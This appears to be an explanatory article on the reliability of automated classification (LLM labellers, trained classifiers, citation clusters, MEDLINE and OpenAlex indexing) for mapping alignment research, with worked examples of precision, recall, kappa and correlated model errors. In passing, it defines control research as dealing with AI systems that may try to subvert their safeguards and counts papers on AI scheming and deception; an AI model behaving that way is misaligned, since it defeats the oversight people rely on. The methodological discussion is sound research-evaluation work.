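# Reliability of automated classification for mapping the alignment research literature

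## How a research field is mapped by machine

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. The definition used by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that AI should do this without harmful side effects and that humans should still be able to oversee and control it. "AI safety research" is a broader term that includes alignment. Some definitions of it also include most work on bias and robustness, while others cover only misalignment, misuse and catastrophe.

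A landscape map is a count, chart or taxonomy that its makers present as a picture of what a research field works on. The AI safety literature is now too large for a small team to read. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the number of AI safety articles released between 2018 and 2023 at about 45,000, using a deliberately broad definition. Map-makers therefore leave most of the reading to software, mainly classifiers, which assign each paper to one or more predefined categories.

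People make such maps for practical reasons. Newcomers need to know what there is to work on. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an early attempt to collect and analyse the alignment literature, found that this was hard for outsiders to see because researchers spread their ideas over many media to save time. Funders need to decide where to put their money. UK AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, has brought its total support for alignment research to £27 million. Others are looking for neglected problems. *AI safety* (2020) set out to gather evidence of where contributions would be most valuable, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong that tracks papers at three large machine learning conferences, gives a similar motive.

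The field is unusually hard to map, partly because it has so few institutions of its own. arXiv, the preprint server that carries much of machine learning, divides computer science into 40 categories, none of them for alignment or safety. Its machine learning category includes robustness, explanation and fairness alongside other machine learning topics. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* notes that the field also has no authoritative journal and no accepted standard for what belongs in it.

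Vocabulary also makes the literature harder to search. "Alignment" can mean lining up images or sequences, and when Arb Research, which reviews technical AI safety every year, searched arXiv for the word, it had to filter out papers on sequence indexing. Some academics use the competing term "steerability". Much of the work also never reaches a journal or conference. In a 2022 survey cited by *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, their primary platform for sharing research.

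### Five steps, and the error that enters at each

The makers of a map collect records of papers, decide which belong to the field, sort those into subfields, count the results and interpret the counts.

A record usually consists of a title, an abstract, and where and when the paper appeared. The danger at this step is coverage error, in which a paper is missing from the collection and so is never classified. The LessWrong tracker covers 55,794 accepted papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2026. It therefore leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its makers call a large part of safety work. ETO's count omits non-public research and articles that appeared only in Chinese. Ordinary tests of the classifier don't reveal coverage error because they use only papers from the collection. A broader search helps but takes more labour. Arb Research searched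 arXiv by phrase, added all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers and every Alignment Forum post, and still warned that the omission of a paper is not strong evidence against its relevance.

A map makes a boundary error when it wrongly includes or excludes a paper under its own definition of the field. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) provides a rare measurement of such errors. The study searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, by keyword, grouped the results into topic clusters, and removed the clusters that were clearly about something else, such as medical language processing or code generation. Annotators then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and found an alignment focus in only 497. The automatic filter alone would have overstated this literature by 59%. This figure covers only wrongly included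 papers, because the annotators did not read the ones the filter had dropped.

A label is a boundary error only if it violates the definition in use, so maps that define the field differently can disagree without either being wrong. ETO's definition of AI safety includes undesired bias in AI systems. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) mapped 69,290 conference papers to test whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and deliberately used a narrower definition that puts most work on social bias in language models in a separate class, AI ethics. A paper measuring racial bias in a chatbot would therefore normally count as AI safety research on ETO's map and as ethics on theirs. ETO's *Documentation* for its subject labels on OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, acknowledges that there is "no objectively correct answer" to whether a particular article counts. Some written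 rules leave room for dispute even among people who accept them. One task in *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark for text classifiers, counts a paper as safety research only if concern about transformative AI motivated it, and the instructions admit that judging motivation is subjective.

Sorting errors put a paper in the wrong subfield, or in only one subfield when it belongs in several. Silva and Oduro give each safety paper a single primary subdomain, whereas Arb Research lets the same work appear at several points of its tree. Errors distort the counts of small categories most. Silva and Oduro count 761 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 14 on scheming and deception. If 14 more papers on deception had been filed under interpretability because they used its tools, moving them would shrink the interpretability count by about 2% and double the count for scheming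 and deception.

Counting papers introduces its own errors. Databases overlap, so the same paper can appear more than once. When de la Torre-López, Ramírez and Romero (2024) pooled searches of five databases in *Artificial intelligence to automate the systematic review of scientific literature*, 2,417 of their 9,027 references were duplicates. Raw counts also don't account for growth in the conferences themselves. On the LessWrong tracker, safety papers rose more than 100-fold, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, but their share of accepted papers rose about 25-fold. The 2026 figure is incomplete because it lacks NeurIPS.

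The characteristic mistake in interpreting a map is the false gap, an area that looks empty or thin although papers on it exist. Control research asks how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their safeguards. The tracker finds 9 control papers among 2,328 safety papers over eight years. Arb Research, which searches more widely, lists 22 outputs on control for the year to November 2025 alone. The two maps may define the category differently, but coverage probably explains much of the difference. The tracker's stated finding is that control is nearly absent "from conference proceedings", which does not imply that little control research exists.

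### Ways of labelling a paper

The simplest method labels a paper by the journal or conference that published it. This works for fields with their own venues, which alignment mostly lacks. Of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, 97.1% appeared at general machine learning and language processing conferences, where even in 2025 safety made up only 6.4% of accepted papers. A venue label would have to include or exclude those conferences whole. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, will not change this soon. It is meant for theoretical or otherwise principled work and excludes most benchmark papers, capability evaluations without a conceptual advance and surveys without deep synthesis.

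Citation links can be used to group papers without relying on the author's choice of words. CSET sorted the world's scientific literature into research clusters, groups of publications that cite one another more than they cite publications in other groups. The current version uses text similarity as well as citations to form nearly 92,000 clusters, according to ETO's *Documentation* for its Map of Science. The clusters have no subject names, so ETO has to work out what each is about. Its AI safety filter returns every cluster in which at least 10% of the last five years' articles count as AI safety research. Up to 90% of those articles can be about something else, so the filter is useful for finding related research but misleading for counting AI safety papers.

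A trained text classifier labels papers one at a time, having learned from labelled examples which patterns of words go with which label. To find AI papers in general, CSET could train SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, on arXiv papers whose authors had already chosen categories such as artificial intelligence or machine learning. AI safety has no such category, so ETO had to make its own examples. CSET staff labelled articles by hand against a written definition, revising it as they went. ETO then used weak supervision, which meant writing many small rules based on keywords or other clues such as publication year. It kept the rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74% of the articles a rule picked out belonged under the label. These rules labelled a large training set, imperfectly, for the final classifier. Running such a classifier over millions of papers takes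 little computing, but its definition of the field is implicit in its training data, so changing the definition means labelling and training again.

A large language model (LLM) can classify papers without being trained for the task first. The map-maker defines each category in writing, and the model reads a paper's title and abstract and returns a label. This is now the usual choice for new maps of safety research. Both the LessWrong tracker and Silva and Oduro used versions of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open-weight model. Unlike keyword search, an LLM can use context to tell whether "alignment" means value alignment or image registration. The labels depend heavily on the written definitions, which Silva and Oduro call their "main design decision".

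Map-makers also combine methods. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used hand-compiled lists of 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords and sent only papers matching at least one keyword to an LLM for a decision, which left 6,442 papers. This takes fewer LLM calls than classifying every paper, but it misses relevant papers that contain none of the keywords. *AI on AI* (2024) used the LLM first. A GPT model labeled a sample of papers from an expert definition of AI, and a smaller classifier learned from those labels. The classifier reached 82% accuracy on papers from 13 leading AI conferences, nine percentage points higher than one trained on arXiv's own categories.

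Unlike the methods above, a topic model does not need categories named in advance. It groups papers by their words or meaning, and people then work out what each group is about. The grouping often relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. De la Torre-López and colleagues recommend this kind of clustering for a first survey of an unfamiliar subject because it needs no predefined topics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) used a related method, building a graph of terms that occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety work. The graph had four clusters, which the paper presents as evidence that AI safety extends ordinary technological safety practice. Such groups are real patterns in the text, but they need not match the divisions that researchers care about. Arb Research tried automated clustering for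 its own taxonomy and judged the result not very good.

### How good is a classifier?

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 papers, and 100 of them are alignment research. Prevalence, the true share of papers in the category, is then 10%. A classifier flags 110 papers as alignment research, and 80 of those flags are correct.

| | Alignment research | Not alignment research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
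| Flagged | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 870 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged papers that deserve the flag: 80 / 110, or 73%. Recall is the share of papers deserving the flag that receive it: 80 / 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of papers not deserving it that the classifier correctly leaves alone: 870 / 900, or 96.7%. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

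F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 76%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two when they differ a lot. A classifier therefore cannot get a good F1 by flagging every paper or only the few likeliest ones. F1 does not count the 870 correct rejections.

Precision usually trades off against recall, and which matters more depends on the next step. Silva and Oduro ran their LLM in two stages and told the first to keep a paper in uncertain cases, which favours recall. A later stage can remove a wrongly kept paper but cannot recover one that the first stage dropped. The second stage confirmed 2,182 of the 3,172 papers that the first marked as safety research.

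Accuracy, the share of all papers labelled correctly, is the measure most likely to mislead. The classifier in the table labels 80 + 870 papers correctly, so it is 95% accurate. But a program that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate, with a recall of zero. The rarer the category, the higher that program's accuracy. Safety papers make up 4.2% of the LessWrong tracker's collection, so by the tracker's own labels a program that flagged nothing would be 95.8% accurate. Precision also tends to drop as a category gets rarer, even if recall and specificity hold steady.

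The 82% in *AI on AI* comes from papers at AI conferences, where presumably the great majority are about AI. The figure therefore mostly reflects how many AI papers the classifier catches, and is weak evidence of how often it would flag a chemistry or economics paper as AI.

Every number computed from the table also depends on the column totals, which nobody knows in advance for a real collection. People have to label a sample and treat their labels as the truth. Because labellers sometimes disagree, map-makers also report measures such as Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement between two labellers corrected for chance.

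## What a label is checked against

A classifier's measured error rate is the rate at which it disagrees with the reference labels. When a reference label is wrong, a correct classification counts as an error, and a classification that repeats the mistake counts as correct. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the reference labels came from.

Many people who map a research literature check the labels against a sample of papers they read themselves. Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026), in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, used an LLM to find the biology papers among 22,936 articles on agent-based models, which are simulations of many interacting individuals. They then labelled 300 abstracts without seeing the LLM's answers. Reading is slow, so such samples are small. Labels can also be checked against the categories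 that authors choose when they submit a paper. These already exist for millions of papers, but arXiv has none for alignment.

Other map-makers check a model's labels by seeing whether a second model agrees, or have a stronger LLM grade a cheaper one, as OpenAlex does with AI judges. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract from news reports what companies, courts and regulators did after AI incidents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then compared 375 of the extracted statements with the original articles and rated 325 of them (87%) as faithful. The 87% measures agreement with Claude, which equals accuracy only if Claude read the articles correctly.

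### Cohen's kappa and its paradox

Two people who label papers at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of papers on which the two labellers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random but kept their usual rate of saying "yes". If one says yes at rate a and the other at rate b, then Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

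If two labellers agree on 85% of papers and each says yes to half of all papers, chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. If they still agree on 85% but each says yes to 90% of papers, chance agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, and kappa falls to 0.03 / 0.18 = 0.17. The same raw agreement can therefore give a good or poor score depending on how lopsided the labels are, which is known as the kappa paradox. The same happens when almost every label is "no", as is usual when searching a large collection for alignment papers.

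The usual answer is Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient, which keeps the formula but replaces the chance term with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two yes rates. This term is at most 50% and shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. AC1 is 0.70 in the balanced case and 0.82 in the lopsided one.

Two annotators working for Popchanovska and colleagues labelled each of 300 incident records with up to five of 32 response types. To show what each number leaves out, the table gives their agreement on two of those types, with AC1 calculated from their counts.

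| Type of response | Both said yes | Only one said yes | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court and law enforcement interventions | 50 | 8 | 97.3% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Conflict of interest protections | 1 | 9 | 97.0% | 0.17 | 0.97 |

Raw agreement and AC1 are nearly the same in both rows. But of the ten records that either annotator put under conflict of interest, they agreed on only one. Anyone counting such records would get a different set from each annotator, so here the low kappa is justified and the high AC1 is misleading. A simple alternative is F1, computed with one annotator's labels as the reference for the other's. *The BioScope corpus*, a collection of biomedical texts marked up for negation and uncertainty, uses this method. Because F1 leaves out the records that neither annotator tagged, it is 93% for court interventions and 18% for conflict of interest.

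### The ceiling set by imperfect coders

Agreement between coders also limits how well any classifier can appear to do. Suppose two coders agree on 75% of yes/no labels, about the level that ETO's coders reached on AI safety. Assume that each matches the truth with the same probability p and that they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.75

The solution above one half is p = (1 + √0.5) / 2, or about 0.85. A perfect classifier scored against one of these coders would agree only when the coder was right, so it would appear 85% accurate. A 90% accurate classifier whose errors were unrelated to the coder's would appear 78% accurate.

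Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because a confusing abstract tends to confuse everyone. Its effect is easy to work out. On a yes/no label, two coders disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so

average error rate = half the disagreement rate + the share of papers on which both are wrong

With 75% agreement, the first term is 12.5%. If the coders' errors are independent, both are wrong on 2.1% of papers, which gives the 85% ceiling above. If both are wrong on 10% of papers instead, the average error rate is 22.5% and the ceiling drops to about 78%. Agreement is 75% in both cases, so the agreement figure alone can't distinguish them.

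The coders may also differ in skill. If one is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, 75% agreement implies the other is right only 78% of the time. The classifier's score then depends heavily on whose labels the map-maker uses.

For a rare category, it matters whether coders err as often on papers outside the category as on papers in it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are about alignment, and a coder mislabels 14.6% of each kind. The coder correctly identifies about 85 alignment papers and wrongly includes about 130 others. Scored against these labels, a perfect classifier would have 85% precision but only 39% recall, because it would leave out the papers the coder wrongly included. Real coders probably make fewer mistakes on obvious negatives, such as a paper on protein folding, so the true penalty should be smaller. Still, a low recall figure for a rare category may reflect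 the coder's errors more than the classifier's.

A classifier trained on the same coder's labels may also score above the 85% ceiling by reproducing that coder's mistakes, so a score that high doesn't show that it is accurate.

The derivation also assumes that each paper has a true label. Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs*, doubt this for many categories of medical paper. The official definition of a case report, for instance, does not distinguish it from a case series. They propose a score between 0 and 1 for the probability that a trained curator would apply the label. A paper scored 0.5 is borderline, so a curator who applies the label to it has not made an error.

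Labels are more reliable when coders reconcile them. For *Abbreviation definition identification based on automatic precision estimates*, four annotators marked abbreviations in the same 250 medical abstracts and then agreed on a final version. Labels reconciled by a pair of annotators were closer to that version than any one annotator's were, though the same people produced both. Rereading can resolve many disagreements. When pairs of coders in Pugh and colleagues' study decided whether each abstract was from a biology paper, they first agreed on 96% of them. Rereading settled 11 of the 12 disagreements, which suggests that most were slips.

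### How consistent people are

The longest record of people labelling papers comes from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical journals. Its indexers read the full article and choose subject headings from a fixed list, which had 27,455 entries in 2015. *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (Funk and Reid, 1983) compared the headings on 760 articles that the library had indexed twice. It measured agreement by dividing the number of headings that both indexers chose by the number that either chose. Agreement was 74.7% for the compulsory tags, which cover things like species, sex and age group, and 48.2% for the main subject headings. Funk and Reid thought MEDLINE was probably the state of the art in manual indexing. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) compares their results with those of smaller studies from 1968 and 1975. For all headings together,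 the smaller studies found 46% and 48% agreement, and Funk and Reid found 55%.

These figures are not comparable to 75% agreement on a yes/no question. Two indexers who each pick a dozen headings from 27,000 will almost never match by chance, and both may have chosen well even where they disagree. The difference between the rows is more informative, because it shows that trained people agree much better on a short list of required facts than on what an article is about.

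Mork and colleagues use the same measure to judge the library's indexing software. In 2014 the software's overlap with human indexers was 41% for all headings, well below the 55% between people. It reached 54% in a selected group of journals, but there the reference labels were partly the software's own, because it indexed each article first and a person then corrected its list. These figures only partly support the paper's claim that the software's consistency with human indexers is comparable to the consistency between people.

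More recent work also finds less agreement on narrow categories than on broad ones. Pugh and colleagues' pairs agreed on 96% of abstracts for biology but on 86% for subfields of biology, and a third person had to settle almost half of the subfield disagreements. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BioMedJImpact*, report kappas above 0.8 for whether a biomedical paper involves AI, and above 0.6 for whether an LLM had given it the right AI subfields. Both figures come from 25 abstracts and three annotators from the research team. The annotators also saw the LLM's subfields before rating them, which may have made their ratings more similar.

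People are more accurate when a category has a clear definition. Smalheiser and colleagues cite their own earlier estimate that MEDLINE's indexers missed about 3% of randomised controlled trials and wrongly tagged about 5%. Deciding whether a paper is alignment research is much more like assigning the subject headings on which indexers agreed half the time than like identifying a randomised trial.

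### LLMs compared with people

Popchanovska and colleagues found that an LLM, GPT-5-mini, agreed with each of their two annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators' kappa was 0.76, pooled over the 32 types of response, while GPT-5-mini reached 0.84 with one annotator and 0.88 with the other. The annotators gave identical sets of labels to 27% of records, while GPT-5-mini's set was identical to one annotator's on 48% and to the other's on 55%.

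The study's 300 records and 32 types give 9,600 yes/no decisions. On 517 of them, one of the three labellers disagreed with the other two. That labeller was the LLM 31 times, one human annotator 216 times and the other 270 times. A model that followed the written instructions more carefully than either person would produce this pattern.

However, the design also favoured the LLM. The annotators read lists of actions that GPT-5-mini itself had extracted and reworded from the news articles, not the articles themselves, so its misreadings were already in the material that everyone labelled. Popchanovska and colleagues say that the agreement figures do not validate the extraction step or prove every label correct. An alignment map usually gives the classifier and the coder the author's own abstract, which removes this particular advantage.

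Defenders of LLM labelling also often argue that an LLM is more consistent than a person, even if it is no more accurate, because it doesn't tire or drift between the first paper and the fifty-thousandth. This helps when comparing one year's papers with another's, but only if the model and prompt stay the same. If the model consistently misreads a definition, the resulting errors all go in the same direction.

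The advantage can disappear when the model changes. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five LLMs rate the similarity of pairs of AI safety policy documents from 0 to 5 on each of 15 topics. Three AI safety researchers rated two of the pairs. The researchers' scores had a standard deviation of one point or less on 22 of the 30 comparisons, while the LLMs' scores were on average one to two points away from the researchers'. That gap varied by up to about 0.3 points depending on the researcher, and by 0.4 to 0.7 points depending on the model.

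This is a small test on policy documents, and the prompt had no worked examples or detailed scoring guide, which may explain much of the gap. Still, it shows that an LLM can be consistent with itself without agreeing with other LLMs. Two maps that use the same definition but different models may therefore disagree more than two made by human experts. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, for example by majority vote.

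### Errors that models share

Voting removes errors only if the models make different ones. LLMs learn from much the same text, and there is good evidence that they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

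A stronger LLM is a flawed reference when it makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Kim and colleagues scored models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. Models weaker than the judge appeared more accurate than they were, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Models stronger than the judge appeared less accurate than they were. The accuracy of a cheap classifier graded by a stronger LLM is therefore probably overstated.

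On a yes/no label, two models that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often this happens. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

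If two classifiers each wrongly flag 10% of non-alignment papers and their errors are independent, both would flag 10 of every 1,000 such papers. If their errors correlate at ρ = 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both would flag about 33. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on judging true and false statements, so the correlation for paper labels could differ. In their worst case, 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false.

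Choosing models from different developers seems to do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly. Individual accuracy mattered more than the correlation, so a more accurate second model usually helps more than a more different one.

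Even with a large panel, a majority vote can be wrong when some of the models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on 14.1% the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without reference labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as one claiming that 61 is less than 72 and another claiming the reverse. A model that accepts both has made a mistake. A map-maker could similarly ask whether a paper is alignment research and, separately, whether it is something else. But a model that confidently gets both answers the wrong way round is as consistent as one that is right, so this check misses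 its errors. In the experiments on written answers, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset.

### Checking only the disagreements

Map-makers who use two models often save labour by having experts read only the papers on which the models disagree. Suppose each model mislabels 100 of 1,000 papers, and 40 of these are the same papers. The models disagree on 120 papers. Experts label all 120 correctly and find 60 errors by each model. Measured against the corrected labels, each model appears to be 94% accurate, although its true accuracy is 90%. The check misses the 40 shared errors, so they stay in the map. If the collection contains 100 alignment papers and all 40 shared errors are alignment papers that both models missed, the map omits 40% of the alignment papers.

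Human annotation can also leave shared mistakes undetected. For the BioScope corpus, a chief annotator resolved every disagreement between two student annotators but did not review the labels they agreed on. One student's labels were much closer to the final ones than the other's, so the disagreements revealed a difference in skill, but mistakes that both students made went into the reference labels. In the abbreviation study, annotators reviewed only the items that at least one of two algorithms had found and their own reference labels lacked, and added those they judged correct. This review can raise the algorithms' measured precision, but it cannot find anything that the annotators and both algorithms missed.

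The remedy is to read a random sample of the papers on which all the labelers agree, including those that every model rejected. Pugh and colleagues did something close to this with their single LLM. They drew 150 abstracts at random from the papers it had classified as biology and 150 from those it had classified as not biology. Precision was 95%, and the negative predictive value, the share of rejected papers that were rejected correctly, was 89%. Because the LLM had rejected 15,651 papers, the researchers estimated that it had missed about 1,700 biology papers, which put its recall at only about 80%.

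Checking a rare category for missed papers requires a large sample of the rejected ones. If an expert reads 100 rejected papers and finds no mistakes, the true rate of missed papers could still be as high as about 3%. The LessWrong tracker left 53,466 conference papers out of its safety category. If 3% of those were mistakes, it would have missed about 1,600 safety papers, compared with the 2,328 it counted.

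## How scholarly databases tag papers by subject, and how often they err

Bibliographic databases already attach subject labels to papers, so researchers mapping a literature can sometimes skip building a classifier. The labels take little effort to use and cover hundreds of millions of records. Some describe a whole journal, while others, such as OpenAlex's 4,516 topics, describe individual papers. Nobody designed them to track alignment research, so researchers using them for that purpose need to know how often the labels are wrong and what a correct label means.

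### Categories for whole journals

Web of Science and Scopus, the two best-known subscription databases, sort journals into subject categories, and each article takes the categories of its journal. Wang and Waltman (2015), in *Large-Scale Analysis of the Accuracy of the Journal Classification Systems*, tested both systems with citations. They reasoned that a journal should exchange many citations with other journals in its own category. For each journal and category they calculated

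relatedness = citations exchanged with journals in the category / citations exchanged with all other journals

A low figure for one of the journal's own categories suggests the category is wrong. The table gives the share of journals with at least one such category, at three cut-offs. It leaves out journals with fewer than 100 citations and catch-all categories such as "multidisciplinary".

| Relatedness at or below | Web of Science journals | Scopus journals |
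|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 21% |
| 10% | 16% | 35% |
| 20% | 35% | 56% |

Scopus does worse than Web of Science at every cut-off, probably in part because it assigns more categories, with an average of 2.1 per journal compared with 1.6. It assigns 27 to the *Journal of Gambling Studies*. Missing categories are much rarer. In Web of Science, 2.1% of journals exchanged at least half of their citations with a category they were not assigned to, compared with 4.0% in Scopus.

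Weak citation links do not prove that a label is wrong. In Web of Science, 66 of the 83 biology journals fall below the 10% cut-off, presumably because general biology journals exchange most of their citations with journals in narrower categories. Journals in small categories also tend to score low, since they have few journals in their category to cite. But some of the flagged journals look misclassified. Web of Science puts the *Australian Journal of Management* under management, although only 7% of its citations link it to management journals and 74% link it to business finance journals.

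Scopus has a category called "Safety Research", but 36 of its 42 journals had weak links to the rest, so a search for AI safety papers there would start from a set of largely unrelated journals. Even accurate journal categories would help little with alignment, because safety papers appear mostly at general machine learning conferences. Wang and Waltman left conference proceedings out of their audit, so their error rates don't cover those venues.

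### Automatic subject headings in MEDLINE

MEDLINE labels each article individually with terms from a fixed list, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). It holds little alignment research, but its move from human to automatic indexing is unusually well documented. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 publications on this change in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*. In 2002 the National Library of Medicine gave its indexers a program that suggested headings. By 2022 a rule-based version called MTIA was central to a switch to fully automatic indexing, and in 2024 the library replaced it with a neural network, MTIX. Most articles now get headings within one business day instead of months later. People still review about a third of the records.

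The software's F-score rose from 0.38 in 2007 to 0.74 in 2024. Giustini and colleagues conclude that MTIX has not reached full equivalence with human indexing. People do not score 1.0 on this measure either, though. If J is the overlap between two indexers' headings, as Funk and Reid measured it, and one indexer serves as the reference, the other's F1 is

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

Trained indexers' 48.2% agreement on main subject headings corresponds to an F1 of about 0.65, lower than MTIX's 0.74. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different decades and averages over many articles do not convert exactly. The 48.2% also leaves out the compulsory tags, on which indexers agreed more often.

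The remaining errors are concentrated in certain kinds of article. MTIX uses only the title and abstract, whereas human indexers had the full text. Words with more than one meaning also cause errors. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* found that about 8% of the records tagged with the apple genus, *Malus*, were tagged by mistake. Most of these mistakes came from metaphors and idioms, and one came from a mention of Isaac Newton. "Alignment" also has several meanings, so it poses the same problem for a program that relies on words.

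Software also tends to choose headings that are too general. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* found that 9.6% of the MTIA records it examined had a broad heading where a more precise one existed. To find every paper on the experiences of visually impaired people, a searcher would have to include headings as broad as "Eye". When an abstract doesn't describe the participants clearly, the software may guess. In a pilot study, *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, the program ranked the tag "Male" above "Female" for a paper about screening women for abuse.

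Narrow headings have the highest error rates. Smalheiser and colleagues estimated error rates of a few percent for randomised trials, but they also collected audits of rarer labels. Of the articles under "Overdiagnosis", 26.8% were about something else, such as misdiagnosis or overtreatment. "Papilledema", a swelling of the optic nerve, was wrong on 41% of the case reports examined, and "Adaptive Clinical Trial" was wrong on 46.7% of the articles that carried it. People made some of these mistakes. Researchers probably choose to audit headings they already distrust, so these figures are not a reliable average for rare headings. They do show that indexing can be accurate overall even when a particular label is wrong nearly half the time.

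A fixed vocabulary can also cover some fields poorly. Pharmacists complain that MEDLINE indexes their literature poorly, and Giustini and colleagues report that MeSH had 26 terms for pharmacy, compared with 145 for dentistry. MTIX can't assign a term that MeSH lacks, and human curators have to train it on each new one. A young field such as alignment would be at a disadvantage in any such system.

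Replacing MTIA with MTIX did not correct the older records. *Still a filtering failure?* reports that MTIX separates human from animal studies much better than MTIA did, but warns searchers that the records MTIA indexed are still in the database. A trend line drawn from MeSH headings from 2019 to 2024 therefore mixes indexing by people, MTIA and MTIX, and a change in the line may reflect a change of indexer.

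### How OpenAlex built its topics

OpenAlex is free and covers more than Web of Science or Scopus, so many people mapping research literature start there. Its documentation page, *Topics*, describes a hierarchy of 4 domains, 26 fields, 252 subfields and 4,516 topics. Each paper gets up to three topics. The most likely one is its primary topic, which determines its subfield and field.

OpenAlex's topics began as citation clusters. Tan, Clark and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Topic classification of synchrotron experiment proposals using the OpenAlex model*. The Centre for Science and Technology Studies (CWTS) at Leiden University used the 1.7 billion citation links between 71 million publications to group those that were strongly linked to one another. For each cluster, CWTS gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, the titles of the 250 most cited publications and asked for a label,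 keywords and a summary. OpenAlex adopted the smallest clusters as its topics and used an LLM to place each topic under one of Scopus's subject categories.

Papers cite one another for many reasons, including a shared method or dataset. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* says that citation clusters "do not neatly correspond to specific topics". A short cluster name written from 250 titles can hide this mismatch. The scientists working with Tan and colleagues thought the topic "High-pressure geophysics and materials" combined two separate areas. They also found that some topics' descriptions and keywords did not fit their names, and Tan and colleagues removed the descriptions from the exercise.

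A separate classifier then assigned topics to papers, including new ones that nobody had cited yet. The one OpenAlex used until October 2026 was trained to predict a paper's citation cluster from its title, abstract, journal name and references. It used the references by checking for links to about 120,000 "gold citations", which are papers that rank among the most cited in one topic and in no other. Citing one of these, or citing another paper that did, was strong evidence of a paper's topic.

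### Experts check the old classifier

Tan and colleagues tested the old classifier on proposals for experiments at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility, an X-ray source in Grenoble. Like papers, these proposals describe the work in a title and abstract. The researchers ran the classifier on 5,384 proposals and chose the 209 that had a title, an abstract, a scientific discipline and at least one usable reference. Eighteen scientists, all co-authors of the study, rated the suggested topics as relevant, unclear or not relevant. Three of them rated each proposal.

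The ratings counted as 1, 0.5 and 0, and a topic passed if its average was at least two thirds. By this measure, 56.0% of the suggested topics were correct. The rule is lenient, since one "relevant" and two "unclear" ratings are enough to pass. If a topic must have three "relevant" ratings, the study's counts give 224 correct topics out of 626, or 36%. While 92% of proposals had at least one topic that passed, only 16% had three. The experts' agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.572. Alpha is similar to kappa, but it works for more than two raters and can treat "unclear" as halfway between the other answers.

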